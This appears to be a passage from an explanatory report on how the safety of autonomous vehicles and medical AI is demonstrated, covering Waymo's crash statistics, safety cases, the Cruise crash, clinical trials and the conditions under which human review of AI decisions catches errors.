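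The figure assumes that nobody dies. The same reasoning gives the mileage required when there are deaths:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show, at 95% confidence, a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

A company planning a test also has to allow for bad luck. Even if its cars killed 80% fewer people per mile than human drivers, they would have only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The company would have to plan for nearly 580 million miles to have a good chance of proving that its cars were safer than human drivers.

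Smaller improvements take far longer to detect. Kalra and Paddock used the formula

*n* = *r* × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *r*)]²

where *h* is the human death rate per mile and *r* is the car's. The first number in the brackets corresponds to 95% confidence, and the second to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a car that is 20% safer than people, the answer is about 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so the same improvement in reported injuries would take 161 million miles. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release, and would also need simulation, scenario tests and pilot projects.

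A contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, objected that the calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody puts a driverless car on the road without already having other reasons to trust it, so it is more realistic to ask how much the miles add to that trust.

Suppose track tests and simulations leave engineers 90% sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, with a 10% chance that it is twice the human rate. At the lower rate, the car has a 90% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death. At the higher rate, it has an 11% chance. If the car drives that far without a death, Bayes' rule cuts the probability of the higher rate from 10% to about 1.4%. This takes far fewer than 275 million miles, but it only works if the engineers had good reasons for their initial 90%.

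### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so the distance that looked hopeless in 2016 is now within one company's reach. But it drove nearly all of those miles after opening its taxi service to the public in 2020, which is not the same as proving safety beforehand. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

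| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The table supports a strong claim about injuries but a weaker one about deaths, because Waymo does not give a separate figure for deaths. It says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

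Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that US regulators require. For human drivers, it uses police records from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

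The choice of human benchmark matters more when comparing cities. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's cars therefore appear to have 90% fewer injuries than human drivers in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix, and the difference between those percentages comes mostly from the benchmark.

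The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, provided an outside check. A robotaxi company reports scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention. To account for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, even counting the doubtful ones.

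IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The San Francisco figure is far below Waymo's 90%, probably in part because Waymo's figure covers only crashes with injuries. IIHS also used a benchmark for the whole urban area, without giving extra weight to the busy districts where the robotaxis drive.

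Waymo's injury crashes also differed in kind. Nearly half were rear-end crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. But Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven ones, and that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often. A crash type can make up a larger share just because the others fell further, so the larger share does not by itself show that the cars brake too suddenly. The same caution applies to studies such as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crashes instead of their rates.

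The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that robotaxis often drive empty, which could also bias the comparison because there are fewer people on board to injure. Waymo answers that its count includes injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags go off whether or not there is a passenger. Since airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, empty seats can't explain most of the difference.

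Reimer's objection is harder to answer. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of its miles were driven by versions no longer on the road. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, and that recent miles make up most of the total. Both points are true, so the record is evidence about Waymo's development process as well as its current car.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that happens not to hurt anyone. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles still barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety",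 as Sataua reported. A similar restriction in May had led to corrections that did not solve the problem. Both Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study excluded freeways, so neither could have detected this problem.

### Building a safety case

Miles driven cannot cover every road, software version and near miss, so developers of dangerous machinery write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Waymo evaluates each new version of its software against its own criteria before release, and later uses the crash record to check whether this process works.

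The method can be shown with a small hypothetical case for a robotaxi that passes schools:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At drop-off time, the taxi endangers children on foot no more than a careful and competent driver would |
| Context | Streets near 40 named schools, in daylight, without snow, with one version of the software |
| Argument | The car slows down before a child could appear, notices the child in time, and brakes hard enough |
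| Evidence | Speed logs, 3,000 test encounters in which the car noticed every child, and brake tests |
| Counter-evidence | No test included a child shorter than one metre, and in two trial runs the car was slow to notice a child behind an open car door |

**Claim and context.** A safety claim must be specific enough that evidence could disprove it. "The taxi is safe" is too vague. The context limits what the claim covers. Engineers call the conditions under which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. According to RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this concept has helped people assess ordinary machine learning but is much harder to apply to general-purpose models, because their possible uses are vast and unpredictable.

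Together, the three parts of the argument must be enough to establish the claim. Some arithmetic shows why the first part matters. Suppose a car reacts in 0.3 seconds and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. From 17 miles per hour, it needs 6.4 metres to stop. If a child steps out 4 metres ahead, the car hits the child at about 13 miles per hour. From 10 miles per hour, it stops in 2.8 metres and doesn't touch the child. Better cameras would not help if the child was hidden until the last moment, so the safety case has to justify how fast the car drives before anyone appears. Regulators were also investigating this in Santa Monica.

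The mileage formula also applies to tests. If the car misses no child in 3,000 independent encounters, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. But this holds only if the encounters resemble those outside a real school. Recordings that show the same 20 children 3,000 times are much weaker evidence.

The case should include any evidence against the claim. Its writers can respond by fixing the fault and testing again, narrowing the context, or weakening the claim. For example, they might keep the taxi away from nursery schools until they have tested it with smaller children.

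UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. Much of it consists of prompts about things an engineer might forget, including maintenance, remote staff and people outside the car. The company has to address each prompt or explain why it does not apply, have someone independent assess the case, and keep measuring whether the case's assumptions hold on the road. The standard prescribes no design, road test or maximum crash rate. A careful company can therefore apply it to a new technology, but a reader cannot infer how risky a car is from a statement that it follows UL 4600.

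The University of York's AMLAS method (*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, 2021) deals with the part of the case that concerns a trained model. For software that spots children, its six stages might go like this:

1. Scope: the team works out what the car needs from the model, here to spot a child early enough to stop.
2. Requirements: it turns that into something measurable, such as finding a child 30 metres away in at least 9 of every 10 video frames.
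3. Data: it specifies what the images must include, such as small children, raincoats and bodies half hidden by cars, and checks that they do.
4. Training: it records how it chose and trained the model, and why.
5. Verification: it tests the model on images kept apart from those used in development.
6. Deployment: it checks that the model still meets the requirements inside the car, with the real cameras and brakes.

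Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. An assessor who doubts the result in step 5 can trace it back to the requirement being tested. AMLAS requires the team to justify the 9 in 10 figure from step 2 separately, because a model could pass the test in step 5 even if that figure was too low.

Carmakers also use three ISO documents, which deal with different causes of harm:

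| Document | What it adds | Example near a school |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Protection against faults in electrical and electronic systems | A camera cable breaks and the picture freezes |
| ISO 21448 | Protection when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough | Low sun hides a child from a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Protection against errors that come from AI and its data | The model misses small children because its training images contained few of them |

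Under ISO 26262, engineers grade each hazard by how bad the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well the people involved could control it. That control usually depends on a driver, so designers cannot count on it in an empty car. Under ISO 21448, published in 2022, engineers look for conditions in which the system would fail even though no part is broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both approaches to machine learning.

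A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving may soon make structured safety cases compulsory in many countries. It would also require an evaluation of the maker's test methods and a system for managing safety. If adopted, it was expected to come into force in early 2027, according to the British consultation.

A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its makers had finished a safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the makers had left many hazards unresolved. It also found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so the safety case became paperwork to support that belief. A robotaxi company with hundreds of millions of safe miles could make the same mistake, which is a reason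 to pay someone to look for counter-evidence.

### What happened after the Cruise crash

The school case above covers everything up to the moment of impact, but not what the car does next. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but could not avoid hitting her.

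A driverless Cruise car hit a woman and stopped, then set off again with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Its software had wrongly classed the collision as a side impact, after which a car should normally pull over to clear the road. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise and GM in its *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024). Engineers working with the firm found that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

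Pulling over is a safety feature, so a test of whether the car pulls over after a collision would have counted this manoeuvre as a success. An argument about the crash could also have covered only the first impact, which another driver had caused. To cover the second injury, a safety case needs a separate claim, for example that after any contact with a person the car stays still until someone confirms that nobody is underneath. Staying still also carries a risk, because the taxi can block an ambulance.

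The crash exposed a second omission, in how Cruise dealt with regulators. Staff met them the next day and played a video of the crash, but did not explain that the car had dragged the woman. Connection problems interrupted the video in several meetings. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 cars to change their software. In 2024 it admitted submitting a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

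Philip Koopman, an engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, argued in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that a safety case has to cover how a company responds after a crash as well as how its cars drive. Before a crash, an assessor can test the brakes but can only guess whether executives would tell the truth afterward. Rehearsing an incident would provide some evidence.

### The clinical trial route

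In medicine, developers traditionally test a system on patients and compare the results with targets set in advance, rather than arguing from many kinds of evidence that the system is safe. These targets are easier to test because the medical conditions involved are more common than fatal crashes. A few hundred people with diabetes will include dozens with eye damage, whereas a fatal crash happens about once in 90 million miles.

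IDx-DR, retinal software that needs no clinician to interpret the images, was tested in primary care before US regulators authorised it. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. A trial with expert photographers would not have tested the system as clinics would use it.

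The comparison was not with an ordinary doctor. Specialist photographers took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre graded them without seeing the software's answer. Among the 819 people with usable results from both sides, 198 had more than mild disease:

| | Software said "refer" | Software said "rescreen in 12 months" |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 |
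| No more than mild disease | 65 | 556 |

The software found 87.4% of those who needed referral (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others (its specificity). During the trial, the researchers began looking for patients with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough disease. After correcting for this, they reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above their targets of 85% and 82.5%. The software gave a result for 96% of the patients whose eyes the reading centre could grade.

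Sensitivity was only narrowly above the 85% threshold, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. Of the 581 people whom the software told to come back in a year, 25 (4.3%) had disease that needed a specialist. Whether that is acceptable depends on the care they would otherwise get. An eye specialist might do better, but many people with diabetes never see one. The trial did not follow patients to see whether fewer of them lost their sight.

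### One reader fewer in Sweden

A larger Swedish trial did measure an outcome closer to harm. Women's exams received either the double reading usual in Europe or a reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each exam for risk, and one radiologist read the lower-risk exams while two read those with the highest scores. The software therefore replaced some second readers, and because the radiologists could see the scores, it also advised those who remained.

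The main outcome was interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Many of these are cancers that screening missed, or that grew quickly. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the results for about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
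| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI support was not much worse, which they defined beforehand as at most 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target but did not prove a reduction. Only 175 interval cancers occurred among 106,000 women, and such small numbers limit statistical precision here as they do with fatal crashes, though less severely.

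Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, for example 338 / (338 + 82). It rose mainly because radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and treating them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and only a longer follow-up can distinguish the two groups.

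Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings. This is a strong case for replacing the second reader on most exams, but not for removing the remaining reader, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Vara's system can clear some mammograms without anyone looking at them. A hospital that wants to use such a system needs evidence about cancers among the exams that the software clears alone.

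### Utah hands over in stages

A pilot can also shift decisions from people to software in steps. In January 2026, Utah's Department of Commerce announced that the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The state has an office that can relax some rules for companies testing AI products. The software asks the patient about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes opioids, ADHD medication and injections. This narrow scope avoids some of the difficulty RAi UK described with general-purpose models, because renewing a drug a doctor has already chosen is a much smaller task than choosing one.

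Doctors review Doctronic's first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drugs before they take effect. After that, the software can make the decision itself in that class, without prior approval. At the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was that its treatment plans had matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That evidence didn't cover renewals, and it doesn't show whether the software or the clinicians were right in the four cases where they differed.

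By the mileage formula, if doctors find no dangerous error in 250 reviews, the state can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1.2%. An error that happens once in 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of not appearing in those reviews. A limit of 1.2% might be fine for an error that sends someone to the pharmacy twice, but it is far too high for one that could kill. It is sensible to count errors separately for each class of drugs, because a good record with cholesterol pills is weak evidence of safety with blood thinners. The state could make the handover safer by setting a longer review period for drugs with a narrow margin between a helpful and a harmful dose.

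## Human oversight and when it works

Human oversight means arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. Utah's pilot, for example, relies on doctors to find the software's mistakes in its first 250 renewals for each class of drugs. Many rules on automated decisions are based on the same assumption that a person who checks a system's output will improve the result. Researchers have tested how well reviewers do this, and the results depend heavily on how the deployer sets up the review.

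### What Article 14 asks of a reviewer

The EU AI Act describes the reviewer's job in Article 14, which applies to the systems the Act classes as high-risk. A delivery platform's account-locking software would probably be one of them, because the Act's list includes software that makes decisions about working relationships. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The developer must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

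- **Understand its limits (clause a).** They should know what the system can and cannot do, and be able to spot anomalies. A reviewer at the platform might need to know that the software sometimes blames couriers for orders that restaurants cancelled.
- **Remain aware of automation bias (clause b).** The Act mentions this particularly for systems that recommend a decision to a person.
- **Interpret the output (clause c).** A fraud score of 90 could mean a 90% chance of fraud, or only that a courier's trips are more unusual than those of 90% of couriers.
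- **Override it (clause d).** They must be able to disregard or reverse any output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case.
- **Stop it (clause e).** A "stop" button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. The platform could simply switch off automatic locking, but a car also needs somewhere to stop.

The developer can build these measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police and border authorities.

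The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Deployers of high-risk systems will also have duties on the competence and training of the people who oversee those systems.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it doesn't specify how many errors they should catch. Clause (b) requires only that reviewers remain aware of a bias, which is easier than overcoming it.

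### The condition for useful review

A reviewer can correct the software's mistakes but can also overturn decisions that were right. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

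Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 4% of them wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the 400 errors fixes 200. If the same reviewer also overturns 3% of the 9,600 correct decisions, that adds 288 new errors, and the total rises from 400 to 488. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 72% of the errors, or overturn no more than about 2.1% of the correct decisions.

As the software improves, it becomes harder for a reviewer to correct more errors than they introduce. If 1% of the software's decisions are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those, overturning more than about 0.5% of the correct decisions makes the results less accurate overall.

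A deployer can make the condition easier to meet by choosing which cases people review. Suppose the platform's reviewers look only at the 500 accounts that the software flags for locking, and 100 of those belong to honest couriers. A reviewer who is as accurate as before would save 50 honest couriers from a lock and let 12 fraudsters go. The difference is that one in five of the decisions under review is now wrong, instead of one in 25.

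Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If they are not, each side of the condition has to be multiplied by how bad its errors are. In the example with 10,000 decisions, review does more good than harm if the errors it removes are more than 1.44 times as bad as those it introduces. The reviewer's time also counts against review.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

People who see a machine's answer often catch few of its errors. In *Automation*, Skitka described an experiment her team published in 1999. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping it on target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

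The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions, so they caught only about a third.

Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain this, because the students thought about 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were. They also handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly with the aid, compared with 84 for students without it. The experiment therefore gives little reason to remove the aid, but it suggests that the person using an aid is a weak safeguard against its mistakes.

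Students earning course credit may not try as hard as professionals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through flight scenarios and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

Skitka's team also effectively tested clause (b), with 144 students. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no measurable effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Teaching reviewers about the bias is therefore worthwhile, but these students still followed more than 40% of the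 wrong instructions.

### Doctors given wrong advice

The way an AI system presents its estimates can affect whether they improve human decisions. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), 302 people from 41 countries, mostly dermatologists, diagnosed images of skin lesions before and after seeing an AI system's output. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the system showed a probability for each of seven diagnoses. It did not improve when the system showed a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or a set of similar images.

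The researchers then altered the output so that the system favoured a random wrong diagnosis. The 155 people in this part of the study had gained a median of 9.5 percentage points from normal advice, but lost a median of 6.3 points with the altered advice. People at every level of experience were vulnerable. The least experienced changed their first diagnosis more often than experts did (26% of the time, against 15%), which helped them when the software was right. Tschandl and colleagues concluded that people need to trust AI to benefit from it, but that this trust also exposes them to its faults.

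Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect in mammography. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
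|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study is better evidence of how people respond to advice than of error rates in a hospital, because the researchers made up the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong. But the result still matters to a hospital that counts on an experienced radiologist to catch the software's mistakes, because even the most experienced group misread more than half of the exams that came with a wrong suggestion.

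### When people and AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The table gives the effects in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

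| Comparison | Effect of combining |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks only | −0.27 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but where the AI was more accurate than people, involving a person usually reduced accuracy. In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence level made no significant difference on average.

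*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial that fits this pattern, in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Models have improved greatly since the trial in 2024, so reviewers today are probably more often like the people judging hotel reviews than the people identifying birds.

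These results show that a deployer cannot assume human review improves a good system. They do not show that the deployer should remove the person, because the experiments measured accuracy and similar outcomes, not whether someone had authority to deal with a case the software was never designed for.

### Checking language models

Human reviewers can miss many of a language model's errors, especially small ones. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked a language model's scores for teaching videos, some of which were deliberately wrong. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of the scores that were four points off, but only 29% of those two points off.

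The experts reviewed 312 planted errors and 960 correct scores, so about a quarter of the scores were wrong. If every flag had led to a change, they would have fixed about 137 errors and introduced 96, a net improvement. With the same skill and an error rate of 4%, reviewing 10,000 scores would fix 176 errors and introduce 960. In practice people might do even worse, because they tend to overlook things they rarely see. The experts also seldom acted on their doubts, revising their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of those without one.

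A court can give a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit, for example over a debt, but the creditor's documents still have to meet certain requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant helped people check those documents and cited the evidence for its answers. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and review time fell by more than a quarter. People made 62% fewer errors on one requirement, the balance of the debt.

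The citations may explain much of the difference. Checking an amount against a cited page takes seconds, but checking a score for a teaching video means judging the video again. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites supporting research, which found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much but reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

Most of this evidence comes from short, artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticised the field for focusing on such tasks or on pure theory, and seldom studying what overseers do at work. A reviewer who has approved thousands of correct decisions could well be less alert than a volunteer in a one-hour experiment.

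### Green's objection

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that they assume people can do this job, while the evidence suggests they cannot. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm that it might otherwise have had to fix or reject, because a person is supposedly checking it. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the person overseeing it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called people in this position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

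Green proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extended the criticism to companies. It compared the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. In engineering, a control loop carries information from a machine to its operator and instructions back to the machine. Decision systems often have no such return path, so a reviewer who approves locking a courier's account may never learn whether the courier was honest. Wilson and colleagues urged readers to ask what effect the person in the loop has and what evidence there is for it.

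They go too far in citing Vaccaro and colleagues to suggest that better models may lead to worse outcomes. The losses in that study are relative to the AI working alone. People using the superior AI still did much better than people without it, so a better model can improve the joint result while leaving it further behind what the model could do by itself.

Green's argument is strongest where nobody has tested the oversight. It does not extend to all oversight, because the experiment with bird pictures shows that people can improve on software. His remedy also depends on an agency being willing to publish evidence that might get its own project cancelled.

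### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Human reviewers can also approve a system's decisions with little or no examination. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, an American health insurer, software called PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on a claim matched the tests that Cigna would pay for, and passed mismatches to a doctor. Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica obtained and reported on in March 2023. Former Cigna doctors said that they signed off the denials in batches without opening patients' files.

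Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests, that it matches codes and uses no AI, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care.

If Cigna is right, the consequences were less serious than refusing treatment, although patients may still have to pay the bill. But Cigna's reply does not show that the doctors considered the claims. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if that figure is accurate, software decided these claims and a doctor signed them. For human oversight, it makes little difference whether the software was AI.

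### Time and authority

A reviewer needs certain conditions to do better than Cigna's doctors reportedly did, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for creating them. Overseers need the right information, and they have to notice the relevant signs in it and interpret them correctly. They must also be able to intervene, and an intervention that would solve the problem must be available in time. The paper turns this framework into a template and applies it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Applying the template exposed gaps in the plans, but the paper did not test whether using it leads to fewer harmful decisions.

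Having enough time is the simplest requirement to check. A deployer can measure how long it takes to read a file and work out how many files a reviewer can read in a day. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline marks or on the kinds of mistakes they expected from the AI. The workshops recorded opinions, not how many errors people caught, but the condition for useful review is also a reason to concentrate on cases where the software is more likely to be wrong.

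More time is not always necessary. The people checking default judgments became faster and more accurate, because the assistant made each check easier.

For Gaube and colleagues, authority includes expertise and willingness to act as well as permission to intervene. They warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting the AI's output quickly. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A platform that requires a written justification for unlocking an account should therefore also require one for locking it.

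### Independent information

Requiring reviewers to form an opinion before seeing the software's answer prevents them from simply adopting it. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. Buçinca and colleagues tested several such functions and found that they reduced over-reliance on AI, but *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people rated them less favourably than easier interfaces. Cognitive forcing functions also save less work, because reviewers have to decide every case themselves.

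*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) used a related design for AI-assisted social science. Researchers must approve each important choice before seeing its results, so they cannot pick a method because it gives the answer they want. The design reduced failures, but the study did not observe how long the researchers spent on each approval or what they looked at.

Independent opinions are also valuable because people and AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems for over 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone. This does not necessarily contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, who mostly studied people who made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. A doctor who sees the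 AI's answer first may copy its mistake, which leaves no independent opinion to correct it.

### Seeded errors and samples

A deployer can test its reviewers by adding cases with known answers to their queue and removing them before they affect anyone. Airports do something similar when they project images of fictional weapons onto luggage scans. If reviewers release 50 of 100 accounts that a platform knows it locked wrongly, they probably catch between 40% and 60% of all wrongful locks. The test also needs correct locks, and far more of them, because a reviewer who wrongly overturns 2% or 3% of correct decisions would make only two or three such mistakes in 100 cases, too few to tell a helpful reviewer from a harmful one.

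*EduPanel* used planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch errors, but did not test whether planting errors regularly keeps people alert. Obvious planted errors will make reviewers look better than they are, since the experts in that study caught the largest errors nearly twice as often as the smallest. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how to measure the time AI saves, warns that planted errors can overstate how many real ones people catch.

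Sampling avoids this problem because someone re-examines a random selection of real decisions, including those on which the reviewer and the software agreed. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two people checked a language model that extracts details from clinical trial plans. They agreed with it on 35 of the 40 items where it was least confident, and on all 24 items in a random sample of the rest. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but by the mileage formula for self-driving cars, 24 checks without an error only rule out an error rate above about 12%. *Counting the Bandages* recommends the same calculation before anyone stops reviewing a kind of task, so a deployer that can tolerate errors in 1% of cases needs about 300 checks without an error.

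Neither study compared sampling with reviewing every case. Sampling also comes too late to help the person in the sampled case unless the deployer can reverse the decision.

### A second reviewer

Adding a reviewer can help or hurt, depending on who can overturn the software. Take the earlier example of 10,000 decisions with 4% errors, and suppose that each reviewer independently catches half of the errors and wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions:

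| Rule | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 | 288 | +88 |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn | 300 | 567 | +267 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn | 100 | 9 | −91 |

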